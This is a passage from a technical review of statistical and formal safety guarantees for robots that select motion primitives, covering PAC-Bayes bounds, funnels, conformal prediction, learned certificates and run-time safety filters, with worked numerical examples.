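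Suppose N = 4,000, δ = 0.01 and C = 0.14. If the posterior equals the prior, KL is 0 and R is 9.445/8,000, or about 0.00118. The bound is then (0.3757 + 0.0344)², or about 16.8 per cent. If the prior instead gives equal weight to 40 networks and the posterior puts all its weight on one of them, KL is ln 40, or about 3.69, and the bound rises to 17.4 per cent. Selecting one network from 40 adds about 0.6 percentage points to the bound, and the guarantee applies to that one network.

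The engineers could instead have chosen a network beforehand and used the 4,000 environments only to test it. A standard formula, √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), would then add 2.4 percentage points to the measured cost, for a bound of 16.4 per cent. PAC-Bayes gives a slightly higher bound, but it lets engineers use the same environments to choose the network and to certify it. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, describes researchers using PAC-Bayes bounds both as certificates and as the quantity that training minimises.

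If δ = 0.01 and engineers repeated the whole procedure with new samples, the bound would be too low for at most 1 per cent of those samples. This does not mean that the robot succeeds in 99 per cent of environments.

Even with no failures (C = 0) and KL = 0, the bound is 4R, or 0.47 per cent for 4,000 environments. Lowering it to one in a million would require about 28 million environments without a failure.

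### A drone among cylinders and a quadruped on slopes

*Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (Veer and Majumdar, 2020) uses this theory to train selectors that work from depth images, in which each pixel records a distance. A simulated drone flies through a tunnel of randomly placed cylinders, choosing among 25 primitives. Each primitive's score is the average depth in the part of the image where the primitive would end, plus a correction that a network with 13,943 parameters computes from the whole image.

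The training has four steps:

1. Train a prior on 480 separate environments. The algorithm tries random changes to the network's parameters and moves towards those that lower the cost.
2. Draw 50 networks from this prior and give them equal weight.
3. Run all 50 networks in each of the N environments.
4. Find the posterior weights that minimise the bound. This is a convex optimisation problem, which a computer solves in about a second.

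The first step is needed because a prior chosen blindly would probably contain no good networks. The posterior would then have to differ so much from the prior that the bound would be useless.

Veer and Majumdar also trained a simulated quadruped to cross ground with slopes of up to 35°. Its network uses a depth image and body sensors to set four numbers that define the next half-second of walking, so its library of primitives is infinite. The library's size doesn't affect the bound, which depends only on the costs of complete runs and on the two distributions. The table shows the bounds, all with δ = 0.01, alongside estimates of the true cost from simulations in new environments.

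| Environments in the sample | Drone, bound | Drone, measured | Quadruped, bound | Quadruped, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.02% | 18.34% | 23.87% | 18.31% |
| 2,000 | 22.99% | 18.42% | 21.93% | 18.29% |
| 4,000 | 21.55% | 18.43% | 20.73% | 17.81% |

The measured cost barely changes from row to row. A larger sample mainly reduces uncertainty about the selector and does little to improve the selector itself.

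### Charging the selector for the whole funnel

These guarantees apply only to conditions like those in the training simulation. Veer and Majumdar mention wind gusts that are missing from the training data as a problem for future work. Gurgen and colleagues address it by calculating the cost from funnels instead of from the robot's path. In each training environment, they do the following:

1. Simulate the selector without disturbances and record the sequence of primitives it chooses.
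2. Replace each primitive with its funnel.
3. Count the number k of funnels before the first one that touches an obstacle. The cost is 1 − k/K, where K is the largest possible number of primitives.

Suppose the small robot's planned path stays 0.15 m from the forbidden region throughout its second primitive. The plan is collision-free, but by the end of that primitive the robot may be 0.2 m to either side of the path, so the funnel overlaps the region. Only the first primitive counts toward the selector's result, so its cost is 1 − 1/3.

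If every run stays inside the recorded funnels, its cost under any allowed disturbance is at most the funnel cost. A PAC-Bayes bound on the average funnel cost therefore also bounds the average cost under the worst disturbance, so the training simulation does not need to include wind.

Gurgen and colleagues tested this on their highway car and on a drone flying among 50 cylinders. They drew 40 networks from each prior and ran them in 4,000 environments, with δ = 0.01.

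| Planner | Bound | Measured without disturbances | Measured with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, trained with funnels | 16.23% | 13.77% | 14.44% |
| Car, trained without funnels | 16.66% | 15.78% | 17.38% |
| Drone, trained with funnels | 19.7% | 15.7% | 19.0% |

Under disturbances, the cost for the car trained without funnels exceeded the bound. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because that car's training environments contained no disturbances. The car trained with funnels had a lower cost in both tests, possibly because the funnel cost trained its selector to stay farther from other cars.

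The measured costs do not show how the planners would perform under the worst disturbances. For the car, Gurgen and colleagues drew the disturbances at random from the allowed ranges. The worst-case claim therefore depends on the argument that runs stay inside their funnels.

### Why the bound is not a collision rate

The cost that these guarantees bound measures how much of a run was left when the robot failed. For Veer and Majumdar's drone, it is the share of the 12 seconds remaining at the collision, and for the quadruped, it is the share of the 6 m course not yet covered. Veer and Majumdar nevertheless interpret the drone's 21.55 per cent bound to mean that it will, on average, get through 78.45 per cent of new obstacle courses, and Gurgen and colleagues describe their results in the same way.

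A car could therefore crash in every environment and still satisfy the highway bound. If it crashed after eight of its ten movements half the time and after nine the other half, its average cost would be 15 per cent, below the limit of 16.23 per cent.

The average cost gives a lower limit on the failure rate, because no failed run can have a cost above 1. The car's measured average cost of 14.44 per cent means that at least that share of its runs ended in a collision or off the road. For the drone in wind, the failure rate was at least 19.0 per cent.

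A different cost function solves this problem. Majumdar and colleagues gave a simulated ground robot a cost of 1 for any collision within five seconds and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 environments, they bounded the collision probability at 12.1 per cent, and the measured collision rate was 8.8 per cent. This robot steers continuously, but the same theorem applies to a controller that selects primitives. Gurgen and colleagues' method would bound the probability of violating the reach-avoid property if the cost were 0 when every funnel avoids the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal, and 1 otherwise. The resulting percentage would probably be higher than those in the table, because a run that fails near the end would count as a complete failure.

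### When a disturbance changes the choice

The funnel argument also has a gap. The recorded sequence contains the primitives that the selector chooses without disturbances, but a disturbance can push the robot across a decision threshold, so that the selector chooses a different primitive.

This can happen to the small robot. From y = 0.2, without errors, it chooses L, F and F. If errors push it 0.1 m to the right during each of the first two primitives, it reaches y = 0.5 and chooses L instead of F as its third primitive. Every movement stays within the funnel of the primitive the robot executes, but the third funnel is not the one in the recorded sequence, so the recorded cost doesn't apply to this run.

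Gurgen and colleagues acknowledge that disturbances can change which primitive is chosen, but they do not consider this a major problem. They argue that the tracking controllers keep the robot close to its planned path, so it receives nearly the same readings, and that their measured costs stayed below the bounds. This makes changed choices less common, but a reading close enough to a threshold can still cross it. A strict version would have to list every primitive that the selector could choose from each outlet and use the worst branch to calculate the bound. That would mean analysing the network repeatedly in thousands of environments, with a 2,500-pixel image as the input in the drone's case.

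Another gap concerns composability. Gurgen and colleagues' formula correctly places the outlet of one funnel inside the inlet of the next, but they write that the inlet must fit inside the outlet, and they repeat this for the car and drone libraries. Under the reversed condition, the small robot's L could follow itself, because its inlet fits inside its outlet after a shift. But the second funnel would not cover a robot near the edge of the outlet. The mistake may be only in the wording, but if the software checked the reversed condition, the argument fails.

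The drone's results give some reason to suspect that some runs left their funnels. The bound of 19.7 per cent implies that the average funnel cost in the training environments was between 16.1 and 16.6 per cent. If all runs had stayed in their recorded funnels, the cost in wind should have been about that or lower, but it was 19.0 per cent. Chance differences between the 4,000 training environments and the test environments would rarely produce a gap this large. The training and test simulations may also have differed in some other way, since the car trained without funnels shows a gap of about two percentage points even without disturbances. The drone's cost stayed below the bound only because the allowance for chance, about three points, was larger than the gap.

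### When the environments change

A PAC-Bayes bound limits only an average, so the same bound can hold for a selector that does slightly badly everywhere and for one that fails completely in the 14 per cent of buildings that have glass doors.

It also assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the sample. Gurgen and colleagues introduce their work with the example of a drone that learns indoors and then flies outdoors, where it meets wind and new obstacles. Their theorem covers the wind if the funnel argument holds, but it doesn't cover the change in obstacles, such as from furniture to trees.

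Majumdar and colleagues extended their bound to environments from a different distribution, provided that its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the training distribution is at most a known number B. If c is the limit on the collision rate for the original distribution, the new limit is the largest rate c′ that satisfies

> c′ ln(c′/c) + (1 − c′) ln((1 − c′)/(1 − c)) ≤ B.

In the example, the cylinders in the new environments had radii averaging 0.11 m larger, which corresponds to B = 0.0819. By this formula, a limit of 7 per cent rises to about 19 per cent. With 5,000 training environments, the reported limits were 7.0 per cent for the original distribution and 19.7 per cent for any distribution within B. A policy trained to allow for such changes collided in 8.2 per cent of the new environments. The 7.0 per cent limit would therefore have been too low, while the 19.7 per cent limit was more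 than twice the measured rate.

Engineers must know B to use this bound, but they may know little about where the robot will work. The divergence is also infinite if the new distribution includes environments the original could never produce. For example, if all training cylinders had radii below 1.1 m, any chance of meeting a wider one would make the bound inapplicable.

In *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, Herceg and Antunes (2026) avoid this by measuring the change with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A slightly wider cylinder is then only a small change, even if that width never occurred in training. If the distance is at most ρ, the bound rises by ρL, where L limits how fast the cost can change as the conditions change. They tested this on a simple simulated linear system by shifting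 the average disturbance. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound was too low for every sample size they tried, while the bound with the added ρL held.

This method does not apply directly to robots that choose among primitives. If a cylinder is a millimetre larger, the robot may touch it instead of just missing it, or the selector may pick a different primitive. The cost can therefore jump, so no finite L limits how fast it changes. Herceg and Antunes' cost has no such jumps, because it measures the size of a linear system's deviations and control inputs.

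### Certifying a fixed selector

A policy can perform well on average but fail completely in some environments. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier et al., 2026) addresses this by bounding the share of new environments in which a trained policy's success rate falls below a chosen threshold. To obtain this bound, engineers run the policy many times in each environment of a new sample.

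A guarantee about new environments involves two kinds of uncertainty, because engineers see only some environments and can only estimate the robot's success rate in each. Suppose a robot succeeds in all of 1,000 runs in each of 250 environments. If we allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of error for each environment, we can conclude that the robot's success rate there is at least 99 per cent. Schnitzer and colleagues' theorem combines these 250 lower bounds, allowing for a few of them to be wrong. We can then be 99 per cent confident that the robot will have a success rate of at least 99 per cent in at least 94 per cent of new environments.

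This example needs 250,000 runs, so it is practical mainly in simulation. The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the network or the number of sensor readings. Schnitzer and colleagues tested their method on several simulated systems, including an agent that uses lidar to visit and avoid zones in a given order. The limits they obtained were close to estimates from ten million runs per system. They also describe a guarantee for a single future run, which suits tasks where even one failure is unacceptable. This guarantee can use only one run from each sampled environment, because runs in the same environment are not independent.

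### Calibrating what the robot perceives

Bounds on sensing error hold only for the controller that produced the sample runs. Even adjusting an obstacle detector to allow for its measured errors changes the robot's choices, so the measurements may no longer be representative. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) call this closed-loop distribution shift in *Perceive With Confidence*. PAC-Bayes avoids this problem because it scores whole runs.

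Dixit and colleagues use a pre-trained network that draws boxes around the obstacles it detects. In each of about 400 sample rooms, they find the smallest enlargement of these boxes that covers all the real obstacles from every position in the room. They then use conformal prediction to pick an enlargement that is sufficient in a new room with probability at least 1 − ε. This guarantee holds whatever route the robot takes, so a planner that is safe when it knows where the obstacles are will collide with probability at most ε. A planner that chooses from a primitive library could meet this condition by executing only primitives whose funnels stay in the known free space and from which the robot can still stop safely.

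Dixit and colleagues tested the method in 100 simulated rooms with chairs. For every value of ε they tried, the rate of missed obstacles stayed below ε, but it always exceeded ε in a version that averaged the errors over positions. The method assumes that the obstacles do not move, and in practice it checks only a fixed set of sampled positions.

Other recent guarantees for perception make similar assumptions. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) gives each object on the robot's map a set of possible labels, and with a chosen probability these sets contain the correct labels throughout a mission. *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation* (2026) derives its guarantee from independent trials with random obstacles and a fixed controller, each counted as one data point. Changing the controller requires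 new trials.

### Scores from a vision-language model

*CPNav* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the choice of primitive itself. The robot searches an unmapped building for an object such as a bed. At each step, software uses a depth image to propose straight movements that avoid visible obstacles. A vision-language model, a general-purpose AI model that takes images and text, then scores each movement by how likely it is to lead to the object. The robot executes the highest-scoring movement it hasn't tried and can return to earlier positions if a route fails.

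Such models can be confident and wrong, so Chen and colleagues calculate a threshold below which the robot ignores a movement:

1. In each of 500 sample searches, explore until the robot has found routes to the object.
2. Give each route the lowest score of any movement on it. A route with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 gets 0.6.
3. Keep the route with the highest such value.
4. Choose a threshold that most of the 500 values reach.

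In simulation, the threshold had to preserve the best route in a new search with a probability of at least 70 per cent. To ensure this with 99 per cent confidence, it had to preserve about 75 per cent of the 500 sample routes. For tests on a physical robot, the required probability was only 55 per cent.

This guarantee is weaker than a guarantee that the robot will reach its destination with the same probability. The best route may remain available while the robot explores others, so to arrive, the robot must also backtrack correctly and have enough time. In simulation, it had to stop after 200 steps. The guarantee also does not cover collisions, which the robot avoids only if its depth camera and safety margin are good enough.

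Calibrated scores would be a poor substitute for a separate collision check. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) measured how well policies' outputs predicted collisions when robots followed instructions through buildings. It calculated the probability that a decision leading to a collision would look riskier than one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5. The policies' outputs scored between 0.301 and 0.673. At positions where the robot had not already been blocked, they scored between 0.478 and 0.645, while depth readings scored between 0.714 and 0.851.

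### Comparing the assumptions

The main guarantees limit different quantities:

| Source | Random draws | What the guarantee limits | Main extra assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurgen and colleagues | Environments and the network | Average share of primitives not completed | Runs stay in the recorded funnels |
| Schnitzer and colleagues | Environments and runs in them | Share of environments with a low success rate | The policy does not change |
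| Dixit and colleagues | Environments | Probability of a collision | Obstacles are static, and the planner is safe if it knows where they are |
| Chen and colleagues | Searches | Probability that the threshold removes the best route | The scoring model does not change |

Papers with similar titles can offer very different guarantees. *PAC-DP* (2026) derives a PAC-Bayes bound for diffusion policies, networks that generate a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one. The bound applies to the training loss, which measures how well the network removes noise, and not to collisions. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) does bound a controller's true cost, and its networks keep the closed loop stable by design, but stability alone does not prevent collisions. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), the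 unknown is how the system moves. The guarantee covers random starting states and errors in a learned motion model, but not new arrangements of obstacles.

All four guarantees in the table require new environments to come from the same distribution as the sample. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, because the same program can generate both. A company that samples 400 offices in one city cannot be sure the requirement holds for offices elsewhere, or for the same offices after they are refurnished. The company can still watch for a change by recording the robot's costs in operation. If the average over many new offices clearly exceeds the bound, the distribution has probably changed or one of the other assumptions is false.

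## Can safety be built in by training, or enforced while the robot moves?

Verifying a finished selector can take days and still end without a proof, in which case engineers have to change the network and start again. They can reduce this risk by training the network so that a proof is easier to find. Alternatively, they can leave the network unverified and have the robot check each choice before executing it.

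### Training for a small reachable set

Training affects how hard a network is to verify, as CORA's results on the competition's obstacle task showed. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, pursue this effect directly by making training minimise the size of the reachable set. Their software computes the set in a differentiable way, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in any network parameter would change the set's width. For each training run, the quantity to minimise is

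> error + λ log(1 + W),

where the error measures how badly the network predicts or tracks the motion, W is the total width of the reachable set over all state variables and time steps, and λ sets the balance between them. Early in training the sets can be enormous, so the algorithm begins with predictions of a single step and gradually lengthens them.

In tests with a quadrotor and with a robot pushing a T-shaped object, networks trained this way had much smaller reachable sets and only slightly larger errors. The calculation is also fast. Bounding 100 time steps for six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables took 0.2 seconds, and the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as the spread of 100,000 simulated runs. Long runs are still difficult to bound. When Shen and Chou extended the time horizon for a quadrotor with a neural controller, 42 per cent of the calculations gave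 infinitely large sets. Dividing the starting set into eight parts reduced this to 24 per cent.

A small reachable set can still overlap an obstacle, so this training makes a proof more likely to succeed but doesn't remove the need for one. It also suits the tracking controller inside a primitive better than the selector, because the selector's output jumps at each threshold and the algorithm has no gradient there. A selector could instead be trained to keep a wide gap between its two highest scores, which would make it easier for a verifier to rule out the other primitives.

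### Training from sets that lead to the goal

Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, start from a planned path and work backwards from the goal. For each time step k, they compute a set Λ_k of states from which some allowed command takes the robot into Λ_{k+1}, whatever the disturbance. A robot that always found such a command would arrive safely. Searching for one with an optimiser at every step is slow, so they train a network to supply it, penalising the network when the robot ends up far from the centre of the next set.

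The sets prove that a safe command exists, but not that the network gives it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their network has no formal guarantee, and they test it with conformal prediction. They simulated a simple car, controlled by its speed and turning rate, driving among three obstacles. The car reached the goal safely in all 1,000 runs from each of three starting areas. Conformal prediction gives a probability of at least 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent, that the next run also succeeds.

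This is a statistical test, although Xu and colleagues call it formal verification. The 99.9 per cent figure is an average over all the samples they might have drawn. The sample they did draw, 1,000 tests without a failure, supports only a success rate above 99.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The simulated disturbances were up to three times as large as the stated bounds, which makes the test more demanding, but they were random rather than worst-case.

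The network succeeded in another 1,000 runs from each of three starting areas enlarged by 10, 20 and 30 per cent. It also drove the car to the goal from one start outside the computed sets, where the optimiser found no valid command.

### A certificate for arrival

A certificate is a function whose values prove a property of the closed loop, as V does for a funnel. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, train one network as the controller and another as a certificate V that proves both safety and arrival. For some numbers α > β and ε > 0, V must satisfy three conditions:

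> V(s) ≤ β for every starting state s;
> V(s) ≥ α for every unsafe state s;
> V(next state) ≤ V(s) − ε whenever s is outside the goal and V(s) ≤ β.

V starts at or below β and falls at every step until the robot reaches the goal, so it never rises to α and the robot stays safe along the way. V also has a lowest value, so it cannot fall forever, and the robot must eventually reach the goal. The verifier only has to check one step at a time, however long the run is.

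The small robot has a simple certificate. Let V = 3 − x in the starting strip and in the boxes that the forward proof gave for the ends of its primitives, and let V = 10 everywhere else. V is 3 at the start, and each primitive moves the robot forward by at least 0.9 m into the next box, so V falls by at least 0.9 each time. After three primitives V is at most 0.3, which is possible only in the last box, inside the goal. This certificate contains the same information as the forward proof. Like any certificate that covers only the ends of primitives, it needs funnels to rule out collisions in between.

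Mandal and colleagues find V by alternating between training and verification. They train both networks until the conditions hold on the training data, then use the solver Marabou to search for a state that violates them. If it finds one, they add nearby states to the training data and train again.

The test case is a simulated spacecraft that must dock with another in two dimensions while obeying a speed limit of 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for each metre between them. A network with two layers of 16 neurons, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, docked in all 4,000 test runs but kept to the speed limit in only 30 per cent of them.

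The certificate was hard to learn. The basic method succeeded in one of 25 attempts, each limited to 12 hours, for starts within 1 m of the target on each axis. Mandal and colleagues then set the value of the certificate V by hand in the goal and unsafe regions, so the network only had to learn it elsewhere. This extended the starting region to 3 m on each axis. They reached 11 m by training five controllers in sequence, with each new controller bringing the spacecraft into the region covered by the previous one's certificate. Training and verifying all five took a little over nine hours.

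These five controllers resemble a library of learned primitives, and the certificates prove that one can safely hand over to the next. A simple rule based on the spacecraft's position and velocity, rather than a neural network, chooses among them. The proof assumes there are no disturbances and covers only the ends of time steps. It also gives no useful time limit, because V is guaranteed to fall by only 0.0000001 per step. At that rate, V could take ten million steps to fall from 1 to 0, although comparable networks usually docked in about 50 to 60 steps.

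### Assembling networks into a plan

Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022), in *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, start with a set of finished neural controllers, each trained to drive the robot towards one region. The primitives themselves are therefore learned. A formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, describes the task. An example is "visit region B, but not before region A". The method has three steps:

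1. Translate the formula into a graph of stages. In the example, the robot has first visited neither region, then A, then both.
2. Treat each move from one stage to another as a reach-avoid problem. To leave the first stage, the robot must enter A without having entered B.
3. Search the graph for a sequence of controllers. Reachability analysis accepts a controller for a move only if, after some number of time steps, every state the robot could be in lies in the required region, and the robot could not have left the permitted area earlier.

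The method produces a fixed sequence of controllers, each with a set duration, that completes the task from every start in a given set. Wang and colleagues applied it to navigation tasks for aerial vehicles. It assumes linear motion without unknown disturbances. The search picks the sequence in advance, so the robot does not choose between controllers from its sensor readings. This removes the thresholds that make a neural selector hard to verify, but it also means the robot cannot change its plan if it meets an unmapped obstacle.

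Sun and Shoukry (2024), in *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, train the component networks before the task is known. Ordinary training can give a ReLU network any collection of affine rules, so they choose a family of rules in advance and, during training, make the smallest weight changes that keep the network within that family.

A one-dimensional example shows why this helps. Suppose each step changes the robot's position from y to y + u, and the family contains the rules u = −ky with k between 0.4 and 0.6. From any y between 0.8 and 1, every rule in the family moves the robot to a position between 0.32 and 0.6. An engineer can therefore rely on this movement without knowing which k training will produce.

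When the robot receives its task, an algorithm builds a Markov decision process in which each network in the library represents one possible transition. It then selects the networks it needs and combines them into a planner. Sun and Shoukry derive guarantees for tasks, maps and motion-model errors that were not available in training. They tested the method on a physical robotic vehicle.

"Unseen" has a narrower meaning here than in a PAC-Bayes bound. Training does not use the map, but the algorithm needs it before the robot sets off. In return, the guarantee applies to that particular map rather than to an average over many, though it also depends on a statistical model of how the real robot's motion differs from the simulator's.

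### Checking a choice before executing it

A run-time filter examines each choice just before the robot acts on it. For a selector with a primitive library, it can work like this:

1. Take the primitive with the highest score and shift its funnel to the robot's measured position, with an allowance for sensing error.
2. Check that the funnel touches no obstacle and no space that the sensors cannot see.
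3. Check that the robot could stop safely from every state in the funnel's outlet. This requires a stopping manoeuvre whose inlet contains the outlet and whose own funnel is also clear.
4. If both checks succeed, execute the primitive. Otherwise, try the one with the next highest score.
5. If no primitive passes, execute the stopping manoeuvre that was checked together with the previous primitive.

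The safety proof doesn't depend on the selector, so the selector can have millions of parameters and work from camera images. The filter needs only geometric checks, which are fast enough to run while the robot moves, as Majumdar and Tedrake showed with a ground vehicle.

A safety check needs to cover both the primitive and whether the robot can still avoid a collision after it ends. Suppose a robot brakes at 1 m/s² and a primitive leaves it 0.3 m from a wall, moving toward it at 1 m/s. The primitive is free of collisions, but the robot now needs 0.5 m to stop, so it will crash unless it can turn away in time.

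Given the stopping manoeuvre, safety can be proved by induction, by showing that each time the robot chooses a motion primitive, it has a manoeuvre that stops it safely from its current state.

- At the start, the robot stands still in free space, and staying there is such a manoeuvre.
- Suppose the claim holds at one choice, and the filter accepts a primitive. The robot stays in the primitive's funnel, which is clear, and ends in its outlet. The filter has already checked a stopping manoeuvre for every state in that outlet, so the claim holds at the next choice.
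- Suppose instead that the filter rejects every primitive. The robot executes the stopping manoeuvre it already has, which is safe by assumption. It ends at rest, and staying there is again a safe manoeuvre.

The robot therefore never hits a stationary obstacle, however many choices it makes. The proof assumes that the funnels are sound, the sensing errors stay within their bounds and the robot can remain at rest. A fixed-wing airplane cannot stop in flight, so its fallback could be a circle whose funnel has its outlet inside its inlet, which lets the airplane repeat the circle until it runs out of fuel.

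Reachability-based safeguards for reinforcement learning apply the same idea during training, when the network still makes many bad choices. They replace each unsafe choice before the robot executes it, so the robot can learn by trial and error without colliding.

The filter itself must be proven safe. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* tested a learned filter that overrides commands when a neural network classifies them as unsafe. Training had enforced the safety conditions only at sampled states, and 46.4 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs were safe.

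### How much room a ground robot needs to stop

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved exactly when a wheeled robot may do something other than brake. In their model, the robot decides at least once every ε seconds. It can always brake at rate b, and it may accelerate at up to A along a new curve only if its distance from every obstacle is greater than

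> v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv),

where v is its speed. The first term is the distance it needs to stop from its current speed. Before the next decision, the robot may travel a further Aε²/2 + εv while accelerating, and it then needs A/b times that distance to brake away the speed it has gained. Mitsch and colleagues checked the proof with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. It holds for all values of A, b and ε, and for any method of choosing among the permitted curves, including a neural network.

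They then proved versions of the condition for inexact sensors, weak actuators and moving obstacles. The table applies them to a robot with A = b = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, travelling at a measured speed of 1 m/s.

| Situation | Required distance |
|---|---|
| Stationary obstacles, no errors | 0.71 m |
| Position known to within 0.05 m | 0.76 m |
| Speed known to within 0.1 m/s | 0.84 m |
| Brakes and motor may deliver only half of what the controller commands | 1.32 m |
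| Obstacles may move at up to 1 m/s | 1.91 m |

Weak brakes matter far more than sensing errors of this size. The worst case is a robot that accelerates at full power on good ground and then has to brake on a slippery patch.

For moving obstacles, the guarantee is weaker. No robot can prevent something from running into it, so Mitsch and colleagues prove "passive safety", meaning that the robot is at rest whenever a collision happens. A robot could satisfy this by stopping in the path of a vehicle that has no time to brake, so they also prove a stronger property, that the robot leaves others enough room to stop. An obstacle that moves at up to 1 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and reacts within half a second needs 1 m. Another version, for robots that see only what is in front of them, requires the robot to be able to stop within the area it can see.

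The distance depends strongly on the time between decisions. If a robot executes each primitive for a full second without interruption, ε = 1 and the distance for stationary obstacles rises from 0.71 m to 3.5 m. Engineers can reduce it again by letting the robot interrupt a primitive to brake, but then a safe stopping manoeuvre must exist from every point of the funnel, not only from its outlet.

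The formula also ignores the direction of travel. Mitsch and colleagues give the example of a robot that drives round a small circle twice in one second, covering 4 m. The simple condition requires 4 m of clearance, even though the robot stays within about 0.64 m of where it started. They proved a refined condition that measures the distance from an obstacle to the curve the robot follows. A funnel refines this further by enclosing the particular movement that the robot is about to make.

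### Large planners with a verified library

Some robots plan with generative models, networks that produce a whole path from an image, a text instruction or random noise. These networks are much too large for current verification tools. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* presents SaGe-MP, a method that avoids analysing them:

1. Before operation, draw sample paths from the planner.
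2. For each path, use a small tracking network, typically with two layers of eight neurons, to follow it. Compute the reachable set of the robot with this controller.
3. Store the path if the set avoids all obstacles and ends inside the goal.
4. In operation, let the planner propose a path, then follow the stored path closest to it.

The stored paths form a primitive library, and the planner acts as the selector. The robot executes a verified path whatever the planner proposes. In simulations of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, 78.5 per cent of the paths from a diffusion model were safe when the robot executed them directly, and 94.4 per cent were safe with the tracking controller. With a vision-language model planning for a wheeled robot, 16 per cent of 50 trials were safe even with the tracking controller. SaGe-MP certified every start in the same starting sets as safe.

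Verification happens in advance and is slow, taking about two minutes per path for the planar quadrotor and 36 minutes for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. If obstacles move before the robot sets off, checking the stored sets against the new positions takes about 0.12 seconds.

With a small library, the robot may have to follow a path quite unlike the one the planner proposed. If each path the planner samples has probability p of being similar enough to the proposed one, about ln(1/α)/p samples are enough for the library to contain such a path with probability 1 − α. For p = 0.05 and α = 0.01, this is 93 samples. This estimate assumes that the robot moves without disturbances. The safety proof allows for disturbances, but it models motion in steps of 0.05 or 0.1 seconds and does not cover the moments between steps.

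Each stored path leads all the way to the goal, so the robot chooses only once per run and its paths do not have to be composable. This is practical if the starting area, the goal and the obstacles are known in advance. A robot that explores as it moves has to compute reachable sets during the run.

Shen and Chou do this with the software they use for training. For each plan, their planner samples many sequences of commands, computes a reachable set for each and picks the sequence with the lowest cost. It made about 10 plans per second on a robot arm pushing the T-shaped object. In simulations with large disturbances, it succeeded more often than a planner that ignored reachable sets.

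However, the planner adds a penalty to the cost of an unsafe plan instead of rejecting it. Suppose one plan costs 10 and has a penalty of 2 because its reachable set slightly overlaps an obstacle, while a safe plan costs 13. The planner picks the unsafe plan because its total cost is only 12. The planner also keeps no verified fallback, so the induction proof does not apply. Its reachable sets are guaranteed only for the learned model of the motion. Engineers could turn the planner into a filter by making it reject every plan whose reachable set overlaps an obstacle and adding a stopping manoeuvre.

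### Safe but stuck

The main objection to run-time filters is that they can keep a robot safe but prevent it from ever reaching its goal. Suppose the small robot has a fourth primitive, standing still, and starts at exactly y = 0, where the selector chooses F. The filter accepts F because the robot ends at x = 1.1 at most and can stop there. If no errors occur, the robot reaches (1, 0). The selector chooses F again, but the filter rejects it because the obstacle is straight ahead. The filter also rejects L and R because the robot would hit a corner of the obstacle before it had moved far enough to the side. The robot therefore stands still, and because the next reading is again 0, it stays there forever.

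A robot can fail by turning endlessly as well as by stopping. Amir and colleagues found endless turning in their TurtleBot policies, and a filter would not interrupt it because a round robot can turn on the spot without hitting anything.

One reply is to prove that the safety rules still allow the robot to reach its goal. Mitsch and colleagues did this for a robot that drives along a straight line without obstacles and has to stop at a waypoint. They added a speed limit near the waypoint so that the robot cannot overshoot, then proved that no run passes beyond the goal region and that at least one run enters it. This is weaker than the reach-avoid property, which requires every run to arrive. That property cannot hold in their model, because a stationary robot is always allowed to remain stationary. Engineers therefore still have to show that their selector brings the robot to the goal.

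Proving that a robot will reach its goal among moving obstacles requires assumptions about how those obstacles behave, because one could follow the robot and block every new route it tries. Mitsch and colleagues argue that such a proof has to specify which kinds of obstruction the robot can handle, rule out conflicting goals, such as two robots that both want to stay in the same place, and define progress in a way that allows detours.

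A stronger reply is to replace the stopping manoeuvre with a fallback that leads to the goal. The filter then accepts a primitive only if, from every state in its outlet, a verified sequence of primitives reaches the goal within the remaining number of choices. The same induction proves the whole reach-avoid property, because at every choice the robot has a verified way to reach the goal in time and departs from it only if the new primitive leaves it with another.

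For the small robot at y = 0, the sequence L, L, F is such a fallback. After the first L, y is between 0.4 and 0.6, high enough to pass the obstacle. After the second L, y is between 0.8 and 1.2, and after F it is between 0.7 and 1.3, inside the goal. The filter now rejects F as the first primitive, because no sequence of two more primitives is certain to reach the goal after it. It also rejects R, because the goal lies to the left, so the robot starts with L and reaches the goal.

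SaGe-MP has this property because every stored path ends in the goal. A certificate like the one for spacecraft docking could also provide it. The filter would accept a choice only if V is certain to fall, and would otherwise switch to the controller verified with V.

A fallback that leads to the goal requires a map of the whole route. In a building the robot has never seen, it may be able to verify only that it can stop within the visible part of the room. Engineers can then use a filter to prevent collisions and a statistical method to bound how often the robot fails to reach the goal. For a PAC-Bayes bound, they would run the selector with its filter in the sample environments and count every run that ends short of the goal as a failure. A bound computed without the filter would not apply to the filtered robot, because the filter changes the closed loop.

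## Do the guarantees hold on a physical robot?

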